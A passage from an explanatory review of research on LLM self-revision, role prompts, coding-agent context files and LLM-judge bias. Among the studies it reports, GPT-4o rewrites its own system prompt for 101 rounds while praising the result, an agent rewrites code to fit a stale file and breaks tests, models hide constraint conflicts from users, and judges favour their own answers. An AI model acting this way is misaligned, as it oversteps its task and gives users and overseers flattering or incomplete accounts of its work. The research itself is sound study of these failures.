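People improved on all three tasks. The models barely changed on two of them, and all got worse at the third, rating film reviews, where their error rose by 5% to 29%. These percentages look large partly because the measure squares each miss. Claude's typical miss grew from about 1.26 to 1.43 points on the ten-point scale. People also started with the most room to improve on this task, and four of the five models rated the reviews more accurately on their first attempt than people did after revising. But in math, people started ahead of most of the models and still gained five points, while the newer models GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 lost 0.4 and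 1.1 points.

People revised less often than the models, and more of their changes were improvements. The models made helpful and harmful changes at about the same rate.

The wording of the request caused some of the loss of accuracy in the film ratings. The request described the earlier rating as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues instead told the models to revise only if they found a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. The 5% to 29% range therefore applies to requests that invite disagreement, as many self-critique prompts do.

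On the math task, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, compared with 0.9 to 1.6 times for film ratings. But they often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. To isolate this problem, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each math answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix a third of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, but GPT-4o only matched guessing (33.4%), and Mistral (17.1%) and Llama (16.8%) did much worse. All five still scored higher than they had without the signal, partly because they kept at least 97% of their right answers.

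### Swapping the drafts

The models might have failed because their first answers were too poor. Tao and colleagues tested this by having people and models revise each other's answers, then subtracting the share of harmful changes from the share of helpful ones. People almost never made answers worse on balance, whoever wrote them. Models mostly made each other's film ratings worse but improved people's ratings, which were less accurate to begin with. In math, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved answers from most sources, and it improved answers from weaker sources more.

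Tao and colleagues conclude that the revision step is at fault, not the draft. The results also suggest that a revising model largely replaces the earlier judgment with its own usual one, which would help when the earlier judgment was worse and hurt when it was better. Measurements of the math explanations support this: on a numerical map of meaning, each model's revised explanations were closer to the average of its own fresh attempts than its first explanations were. People's revisions didn't show this shift.

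Revised math answers were also about as accurate as fresh ones. Tao and colleagues ran each task ten times with the draft in view and ten times without it. In math, four of the five models did equally well either way, while Claude did 2 points worse with its draft. On the film reviews, all five did better when they started over. On the event questions, Claude scored 54.8% after revising and 53.0% when starting over. The gain is only four or five questions out of 250, but it was consistent across the ten runs, which makes it an exception to Tao and colleagues' statement that revision never significantly beat a fresh attempt.

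### Can a model learn anything from its own draft?

Tao and colleagues explain these failures with an argument about information. A draft depends only on the question, the model's existing knowledge and chance. The model still has the question and the knowledge on the second pass, and chance says nothing about the right answer. In symbols, if *Y* is the right answer, *x* the question and *d* the draft, then

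H(*Y* | *x*, *d*) = H(*Y* | *x*)

where H is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from what they know. Adding the draft leaves this uncertainty unchanged, so the model should have nothing to gain from it.

The weak point is the assumption that the model has already drawn every possible conclusion. The question "What is 47 × 86?" fully determines its answer, yet most people find it easier after writing down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282. These two lines add no information in the formula's sense, but they help because neither a person nor a model can do the whole calculation at once. Tsui's "Wait" removed most of the blind spot, although it contains nothing about the right answer. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the model itself also produced the restated problems.

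The argument also doesn't explain why people did better than the models. People improved when given the same question and the same kind of draft, with no outside information, so the difference must be in how they use the draft.

The paper's measure of information gain doesn't add separate evidence. For questions with one right answer, it is

log₂(*p*₂ / *p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of repeated runs that give the right answer before and after revision. Going from 40% to 50% counts as a gain of 0.32 bits. For film ratings, the formula is half the logarithm of the first error divided by the second, so Claude's 29% increase in error becomes a loss of 0.18 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this only restates accuracy and error on a common scale. True mutual information, the quantity they set out to estimate, can never be negative, so a "negative information gain" here simply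 means that the answers got worse. The results still show that these models seldom gained from rereading their answers, but they don't show that a model never could.

### Smoother translations

Revision seems to work much better in literary translation, where style is a large part of quality. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven language pairs, including English to German and Japanese to Chinese. Each model translated a long passage of fiction, then revised its translation in up to four rounds with access to the source text. Professional translators evaluated four of the models, reading more than a million words in total. They marked errors and their severity, and these marks were converted to scores from 0 to 100.

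The table shows how much the scores changed when the prompt only asked for a better translation. The last column instead shows the change in overall score for a prompt with separate steps for research, drafting, refinement and proofreading. The overall score isn't an average of the other three.

| Model | Overall, first draft | Overall | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall, step-by-step prompt |
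|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.1 | +12.2 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.8 | +4.4 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.6 | +7.8 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.8 | +5.6 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | −7.2 |

Overall quality rose for all four models, and the translators' general impressions improved by 1.3 to 3.7 points out of 100. This is some of the best evidence that unaided revision can improve open-ended work, because human professionals did the rating. But accuracy (faithfulness to the source) fell slightly for three of the four models. Tan and colleagues emphasize the gains in fluency, although for those three models the translators saw larger gains in style and terminology. Fluency started at around 90, so it had little room to rise.

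In a separate test, translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first drafts and revisions side by side, in varied order so that position didn't show which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the revision for fluency in 78 of 80 comparisons. For accuracy, they preferred it in 37 of 40 Spanish passages but only 14 of 27 German ones, about what chance would produce.

The plain request also beat a prompt closer to a full self-critique loop, which had the model list the errors in its draft before rewriting it. That prompt improved all four models' overall scores, but by less. DeepSeek-V3 gained 1.7 points with it, compared with 7.8 from the plain request. The errors the models listed overlapped little with those a separate LLM judge found. A wrong diagnosis can lead a model to change a sentence that was fine.

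Human editors usually look for weak spots and fix those. Tan and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V3 does the same by checking how confident it had been in each word of its first draft. The model changed about a fifth of the words, but it didn't favor the ones it had been less confident in. In a random pair of one changed and one unchanged word, it had been less confident in the changed word 50.3% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The edits may still have fixed real errors, because a model can be confident and wrong.

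### Strong and weak revisers

Tan and colleagues also swapped drafts between a strong translator, DeepSeek-V3, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-14B. An LLM judge scored these translations, so the figures aren't comparable with the human ratings above.

| Draft by | Revised by | First draft | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Strong model | 64.8 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Strong model | Weak model | 85.7 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
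| Strong model | Strong model | 85.7 | 87.3 | 89.8 |
| Weak model | Weak model | 64.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 |

In one round, the strong model raised the weak draft by 18 points, about 87% of the gap between the two first drafts, and the weak model lowered the strong draft by 10 points, about 47% of the gap. Each draft moved toward the reviser's own level. The same pattern appeared in the film ratings, where models improved people's less accurate guesses and worsened one another's.

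Tan and colleagues describe revision as a projection onto the texts that the reviser prefers, limited by the draft it starts from. Their results support both parts. The weak model never brought the strong draft all the way down to its own level, and the strong model's revisions ended slightly lower when it started from the weak draft than when it started from its own. But the strong model also raised its own draft by 4 points, and its third revision of the weak draft was better than its own first draft. The preferred text must therefore be more polished than the model's usual first draft. This would explain why revision helps with literary translation, which depends on polish, but not with guessing a review's score.

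In practice, how much a revision helps users depends on whether the reviser writes better than whoever wrote the draft. A weaker model is likely to make a stronger model's draft worse. When a model revises its own draft, writer and reviser are equally strong, so any gain has to come from polish or from the additional computation.

### What happens to a person's draft

The drift toward a model's preferred style is easier to see when the model starts from a person's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

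The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that shifted the meaning of nearly every essay in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives, while the students' revisions changed the frequency of any word type by less than 5%. When asked for only minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

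Sometimes the model changed the argument too. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the student's reason by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

Some of this evidence is hard to interpret. Maps of meaning also reflect style, and a two-dimensional picture of such a map emphasizes the largest difference, which may exaggerate how uniform the shift was. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how much the essays changed but not how good they were, and a teacher might well have preferred the models' versions. But a student who asks for a grammar check usually wants to keep the argument, so even a fluent rewrite can fail if it changes the argument.

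Training seems to reduce models' tendency to rewrite whole passages. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, note that models often scatter small changes that depend on one another, while people tend to make separate edits that preserve the meaning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to suggest edits that a writer could accept or reject one at a time. An edit counted as humanlike only if it kept the sentence's meaning, didn't make the sentence less fluent and resembled the way people add, delete and replace words. After several rounds of editing, the trained model made rude or unclear arguments nearly as appropriate as a full rewrite did.

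### Errors that carry over

A draft also influences the model that revises it, which is a serious problem when the draft is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong solution from another attempt, and told them to check that solution and write their own. They chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time. These are the results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

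| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Cheng and colleagues call this effect contextual drag. They studied how it happens using the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks players to combine four numbers into an expression equal to 24. Each expression has a tree structure, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Models that had seen a wrong solution tried new calculations, but their expressions were closer in structure to the wrong one than those of models that hadn't seen it.

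Even when told that the draft was wrong, most models still did worse on most tasks than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B's next answer was worse even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The Nemotron models did better, and sometimes beat their normal accuracy when they had spotted the error.

Real loops are less harsh than this test because many first drafts are right, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts usually help. They also ran a normal loop in which GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models with the worst drag, repeatedly revised its own answers, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy declined from round to round, while a vote among its independent answers became steadily more accurate with more answers. The advantage of voting in the previous section may come partly from the fact that an independent attempt can't be influenced by mistakes in an earlier one.

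Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. On one set of ten competition problems, its accuracy when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had scored without a draft before this training. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts. A user who suspects that an answer is wrong can simply start a new conversation, which removes the draft.

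### When the feedback is exactly right

The best current models can fix nearly all their mistakes when they are given a perfect list of them and don't have to find them themselves. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program could check. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, such as how many words to add or remove. The models had up to eight revisions, and they succeeded at a task only if a single draft met every rule. Each type of task had 480 cases.

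| Model | Exact length with required phrases | Required words, often in set positions | Sentence counts with banned words or sentence lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

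Averaged over the three types, the models' success rates ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. Model size explains only part of the range, since Llama with 8 billion parameters beat Qwen with 32 billion by a wide margin on exact length. Better first drafts don't explain the differences either. When Llama and another small model, GLM-4 9B, revised the same GLM-written drafts, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%.

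Jiang and colleagues then kept the draft the same and varied the exact number of words they told each model to add or remove. Each model responded in its own consistent way. Some made changes that were too small, and others could add words but not cut them. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged for any request between removing ten words and adding twenty.

In 79% to 90% of failed attempts, depending on the type of task, the model produced a draft that matched an earlier one character for character. To test whether the conversation history caused this repetition, Jiang and colleagues deleted everything except the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. On exact-length tasks, this made Llama 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, and GLM 49 points. But final success rates in these difficult cases rose only to 21.7% for Llama and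 8.3% for GLM.

These results complement RefineBench, where most models could repair omissions once someone listed them. They also suggest a way to correct violations of the constraints that role instructions tend to break. A program can count words or commas and report any violation, and the strongest models will almost always fix it, but no program can report a weak argument as exactly.

### Ten rounds, or a hundred

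If each revision moves a text toward the same preferred version, the changes should shrink from round to round. DeVilling (2025), in *Why LLMs can’t self-correct without grounding*, observed this shrinkage in three small, older models. Each model reviewed and revised its own work for ten rounds, on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing. The study covered 144 sequences. In those without outside help, the share of the text that changed each round fell from about 19% to 9%. Accuracy didn't rise, and wrong answers often remained in tidier form. DeVilling calls this pattern the Mirror Loop.

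In other sequences, DeVilling added one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a test of the code. The amount of change then rebounded by 28%. But new material would alter the text even if it didn't improve the answer, so the rebound alone is weak evidence of improvement. Shrinking edits could also mean either that the model is stuck or that the text is finished, though the persistent wrong answers are better evidence that it was stuck.

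With a newer model and a different task, the same slowdown looked like success. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each. With randomness turned off, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last only 0.03%. At the normal setting, the average size of the edits in round *t*, counting from zero, followed the curve

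edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923 *t*) + 0.007

so, apart from a small constant amount of tinkering, each round changed about 40% as much as the one before. A Gemini model compared three versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final one every time. It raised the average score for clarity from 4.0 to 5.0 and for style from 3.5 to 5.0, and saw no loss of technical meaning.

These abstracts were researchers' finished work, and the prompt told GPT-5.5 to keep every claim and leave good sentences alone. That is probably why the changes were so small and did so little harm, but the prompt also encouraged the model to stop. Only one LLM judge compared the versions, and such judges tend to rate polished prose highly. Wu and colleagues also didn't test whether different drafts of the same abstract would converge on the same text, which would be the most direct evidence that the model revises toward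 a particular version.

Not every model stops revising when it is given the choice. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, test the results and decide when to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all 18 of their runs, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in one of its nine runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still had not stopped.

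GPT-4o's prompts in that run stayed at 200 to 300 words, although about 30% of the distinct words were new each time. Between rounds 49 and 50, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic", but all eight sections kept their structure. GPT-4o described the result as a "remarkable evolution". It accepted over 96% of its own proposed changes, while Opus rejected about 72% of its own. Opus ran about 14 test conversations per round, and GPT-4o ran fewer than three.

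Wu and colleagues suggest ending a loop once the edits become very small. This rule would save money with GPT-5.5, which made most of its useful changes in the first few rounds. It would never have stopped GPT-4o's loop, because the wording kept changing, and in DeVilling's experiment it could have ended the loop on a wrong answer.

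## Why can adding instructions of any kind cost performance?

Even a sound instruction can reduce performance because the model has to process the extra text, usually writes more in response, and has one more requirement to meet. This hardly affects accuracy on short questions with one right answer. It matters more when a task has a fixed budget, the prompt already contains many rules, or the instruction is wrong for the situation.

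### Separating the role from the length

Comparing a long expert prompt with a short plain one doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of length. Hu and colleagues found that longer roles lowered exam scores more, but they didn't test neutral text of the same length. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) included that kind of control when testing 503 public profession profiles written for AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools). A typical profile opens with a role sentence, such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician", and continues for about 2,500 words on methods, software, common mistakes and reporting standards.

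Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 4,500 questions from nine science tests, once with each of five system prompts. The last column shows the average difference in accuracy from the minimal prompt, in percentage points.

| System prompt | Content | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | – |
| Role sentence | Only the first sentence of the matching profile | −0.1 |
| General guide | Advice on scientific rigor for any field, about as long as a profile | +0.3 |
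| Unrelated profile | A full profile from another field | −0.3 |
| Matching profile | The full profile for the question's field | −0.6 |

The 95% interval for the matching profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, so the profile may have made no difference. Thousands of words of advice, relevant or not, barely changed how often the model was right. This result counts against the idea that length alone caused the losses Hu and colleagues saw, though their models were much smaller.

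The effect on cost was clearer. An answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much with the matching profile, depending on the test, and the other two long prompts raised costs by similar amounts. The model also wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as much text with the profile, including its reasoning. The role sentence alone added almost nothing to the cost. A program checked only the final answers, so the results would not show any gain in the depth or clarity of the explanations. Kassis works for the company that publishes the profiles, which makes a bias against them unlikely.

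On one of the nine tests, technical failures could have reversed the conclusion. The provider's service returned errors on the first attempt for 27.9% of requests with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2% with the matching profile. A developer who counted those errors as wrong answers, as can also happen with refusals under mismatched roles, would have measured 54.0% accuracy without the profile and 71.6% with it. The general guide and the unrelated profile did just as well as the matching profile, so expertise didn't explain the gap. Retrying the failed requests reduced the matching profile's lead to 0.8 points.

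### Running out of budget

Kassis also tested agents on 60 bioinformatics problems that required analyzing data files with software tools. Over three runs, the agents solved 56.7% with the minimal prompt and 46.7% with the bioinformatician profile, a loss of 10 points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7).

An attempt scored zero if it reached 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes without an answer. That happened in 88 of 180 attempts with the profile and 61 of 180 without it. Among attempts that finished in the first run, success rates were almost identical, at 87.9% and 87.8%. This doesn't prove that the agents reasoned equally well, because the prompt influences which attempts finish.

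A long system prompt uses up the token budget quickly because the software resends it to the model at every step, and every copy counts. A typical profile of about 4,800 tokens would use about 190,000 tokens over 40 steps, nearly a third of the budget, before counting the agent's own work.

The general guide also lowered performance, but by less, in the one run that included it. Agents solved 36 problems with the minimal prompt, 33 with the guide and 29 with the profile. Prompt length therefore probably explains part of the loss, but these differences are small. The profile made no difference in one of the three runs. Kassis also reused cloud machines between runs, so leftover files may have affected some results. A larger budget might remove much of the gap, at a higher cost.

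### Ten rules at once

Even short instructions add up. Suppose a prompt contains ten rules and the model meets each of them 95% of the time. If success on one rule doesn't affect success on another, the chance of meeting all ten is

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so about four answers in ten break at least one rule. The model looks reliable on every rule and unreliable on the whole prompt.

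Real models do worse than this calculation suggests. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on the same writing tasks with one to ten rules, such as required keywords, length limits and bullet points, and on programming tasks with one to six style rules. The study left out conflicting rules, and a program checked every answer.

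Harada and colleagues then tried to predict how often a model would follow every rule. Their prediction for ten rules was off by an average of 34 percentage points when they multiplied the success rates for each rule on its own, but by only 2 when they multiplied the rates measured with the other nine rules present. Multiplying works with the second set of rates because they reflect how much harder each rule is to follow when the others are present. If the rate in the example fell from 95% to 90%, the chance of following all ten would drop from 60% to 35%.

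The largest drop was in meeting a limit on the number of characters per line of code. When that limit was the only style rule in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro met it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With five other style rules added, their success rates fell to 20% and 2%. Yet across the models, the share of programs that worked stayed about the same however many style rules the prompt contained, so the extra rules interfered with one another much more than with the programming.

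This kind of interference may also explain why roles make models break constraints. Ji and colleagues checked the same constraints with and without a role, so the drop they measured can't come from scoring one more requirement. The role must have made the existing constraints harder to meet. Even a one-sentence role implies many unwritten requirements, such as using professional vocabulary, explaining the reasoning and mentioning exceptions.

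Models that reason before answering did better in tests by Harada and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 went through the rules one by one in its reasoning, a kind of checking done before the user sees a draft. All the rules were simple enough for a program to verify, and the results might differ for a list of ten vague requests about tone and emphasis.

### Context files for coding agents

Programmers now routinely write long sets of standing instructions for AI. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex read a context file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. The file typically describes the project and lists commands and conventions.

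In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Model-generated context files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers, available only for the second set, raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

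The agents acted on the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With a context file, they also ran more tests and searched more of the project. GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more tokens on reasoning, which Gloaguen and colleagues take as a sign that the instructions made the tasks harder, though the increase could also come from the additional testing and searching. Most generated files included descriptions of the project, but these did not help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

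Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, offers a reason for the lack of benefit from context files. With a context file, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. In runs that narrowly failed, Khatri found programming mistakes, such as a bug in an otherwise complete optimization, rather than gaps in knowledge that a context file could fill. The study had at most 17 tasks and would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it is better evidence about why agents fail than about whether context files ever help.

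One warning did seem useful. A project's file mentioned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the full set less often, and its average time per task fell by about a quarter. The comparison covered only five tasks and the result could be chance, but the mechanism makes sense. Context files may not always increase running time and token use, either. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study of rule files in coding tools, cites an experiment in which they reduced both. A file can reduce the agent's total work by saving it a search, but giving the agent more duties adds work.

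### Contradictory and outdated instructions

As prompts grow, their instructions are more likely to conflict. For example, a system prompt may include both an instruction to be brief and a role that calls for thorough answers. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of conflicting constraints, found that commercial models were good at detecting conflicts but often didn't tell the user about them, and instead wrote answers that met only some of the constraints. The user may then blame the model's ability when the prompt was impossible to satisfy.

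An instruction can also conflict with the facts. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects, each with an outdated instruction file. In one, the file required the print command for status messages, but all the existing code used a logging system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each working in its developer's coding agent, then added a feature to each project.

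The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. GPT-6 Sol rarely mentioned it, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote existing code to match the file. In 17 of those 20 runs, the rewrite made the project's original tests fail.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how models rank their inputs. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that commands hidden in a web page or document can't take control. The same training makes models give an outdated instruction more weight than the code that disproves it.

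Xu and Wu remedied this by adding one sentence to the user's settings that told the agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and every run passed its tests.

Some instructions therefore help much more than they hurt. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents had to extend a program using a new convention, but all the existing examples in the code used the old one. Without guidance, they failed all 60 attempts. With a written rule that stated the new convention and gave it priority over the existing code, they succeeded in 59 of 60. No model could have guessed that the developer wanted to abandon the old convention. These results also suggest that agents copy existing code by default, which the outdated files in the other study prevented them from doing.

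### Prompts carried over from older models

A prompt can also become outdated because the model changes. Branwen's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a blogger who complained that the Claude 4 models couldn't do even basic copyediting. The blogger had pasted an old ChatGPT system prompt into Claude, which made it "say next to nothing". Perhaps the prompt contained rules meant to restrain a wordier model, and Claude applied them to its corrections too. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a user can mistake the effect of a forgotten instruction for a weakness of the model.

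Anthropic's advice to delete verification requests for Claude Opus 5 addresses a similar problem, an instruction that is no longer useful. The best-known experiment on this question is in Imran Khan's *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025). Khan gave three OpenAI models school math problems using three types of prompt. One contained only the question, another added a request to think step by step, and the strictest cast the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show each step, and prohibited outside knowledge and common sense.

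| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The strict rules beat the step-by-step request on the older models but lost to it on GPT-5, a change Khan calls a "Prompting Inversion". According to Khan, the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary English too literally. In one problem, a seller sold 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. GPT-5 with the strict rules answered that it couldn't determine the total, because "the same price" might mean Monday's total takings.

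The evidence for a full reversal is weaker than the name suggests. On GPT-4o, the strict rules led by four problems out of 100, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 gave 79 wrong answers with the strict rules and 48 when asked for steps. That difference is less likely to be chance, although Khan ran each prompt only once. But GPT-5 did exactly as well with the strict rules as with the question alone, so the rules only canceled the benefit of asking for steps. The strict prompt also combined a role with several rules, so it is unclear which part was responsible.

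### Do stronger models suffer less?

Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphInstruct*, found only a loose trend for prompt wording to matter less in better models, whereas a steady decline would be expected if better models simply needed less help. They asked eleven models to generate graphs (networks of points and links) that met written requirements. Each model did the tasks with four prompts: the plain request, the request with three examples, the request with "Let's think step by step", and the request with examples that included reasoning. The table shows the gap in quality between each model's best and worst prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

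| Models | Difference between best and worst prompt |
|---|---|
| Three weakest | 0.048 to 0.073 |
| Stable mid-range models | 0.018 to 0.019 |
| Three strongest | 0.040 to 0.050 |

Prompt choice affected the weakest models most, the strongest models less, and those in the middle least. The dip in the middle partly depends on which models count as stable. Qwen3.5-35B also had a mid-range score, but it can't be counted as stable because examples with reasoning raised its quality by at least 0.040. Across all 11 models, capability accounted for about 40% of the variation in sensitivity to the prompt, and the trend narrowly missed statistical significance in one of the two tests.

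The effect also varied by model family. Examples that included reasoning helped all the Qwen3.5 models, hurt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini by about 0.04, and made almost no difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. None of the prompts assigned a role, and Wei and colleagues left out models specialized for reasoning, so the results may not apply to expert roles or to the strongest models of late 2026.

Stronger models seem better at handling many requirements together. In the same study, the gap between the strongest and weakest groups of models was widest when a graph had to meet several constraints at once. That gap was 0.219, about twice the average at the other difficulty levels, excluding the simplest. A long list of compatible rules should therefore reduce a strong model's performance less than a weak one's.

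Bad instructions can still harm stronger models. Xu and Wu tested two agents that used models from 2026, and both followed files that the code plainly contradicted. Claude did so despite identifying the conflict. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the models that followed constraints best without a role generally lost the most when given one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that an irrelevant name or favorite color threw off the larger models they tested as easily as the small ones. A model that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow the unhelpful ones, so users of newer models have more reason to remove instructions they no longer need.

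### Roles and self-critique together

Many prompts assign a role and also ask the model to critique its work, but there seems to be no published experiment that separates the two effects. That would take four versions of each task: plain, with a role, with a loop, and with both. The effect of combining them is

(score with both − score with the loop) − (score with the role − plain score)

If a plain answer scores 70, one with a role 72, one with a self-critique loop 71 and one with both 69, the role adds 2 points to a single draft but takes 2 points away from a revised one. The interaction between the role and the loop is therefore −4 points. Studies that test roles and loops separately could not detect it.

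Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the closest test when they tried a fix in which a model revises a plain answer in character. This helped the two largest models but made roles do more harm in the smaller ones. The researchers didn't have the models revise without a role, so the harm could have come from the role, the revision or the combination. They also suspect that the first draft acted as an anchor, so that telling a model to revise it as someone with little education had less effect than assigning that role from the start would have had.

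All of these tasks had one right answer, so the combined effect of roles and self-critique on essays, advice and other open-ended work has not been measured. A critique written in an expert role might lead the model to add still more detail and push the answer further past its word limit. But a critique that checks the draft against the user's explicit constraints might catch some of the violations that the role caused.

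## How much of the change comes from the way quality is scored?

The scoring method can explain some of the gains and losses from roles and self-critique loops. LLM judges often give higher scores to answers that are longer, more polished or in a familiar style, and roles and self-critique loops can make answers more like this. Simple scoring programs can make the opposite error by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. The scoring method is least likely to explain failures that a program can count directly, such as a missed word limit.

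### What LLM judges reward

The best-known scoring bias favors longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of the four judges it compared. But more than half of the gain in depth that Ji and colleagues measured disappeared once they adjusted for length.

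Judges also tend to favor their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

The bias is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If they put the answer fifth and the model puts it third, the bias is +2. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well. The bias averaged +1.22 places and was positive for all eight models. It persisted when the judges had no scoring criteria, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places.

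Yes-or-no checklists don't eliminate self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues report that Pombal and colleagues (2026) found it even with fully objective criteria. Related models may benefit too, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier findings that judges favor models from their own family and models that behave like them.

Some of this apparent favoritism may occur because a judge that got a question wrong can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chose that answer just as often, it wasn't favoring itself. With this control, about half of the earlier findings they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

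When Qwen2.5-7B judged answers to one set of everyday requests, it gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning on average, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave another model's inferior answers. The difference was 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter version and about zero for the three smallest versions. In this family, at least, the smaller judges seem to have been guessing, while the larger ones showed more real favoritism.

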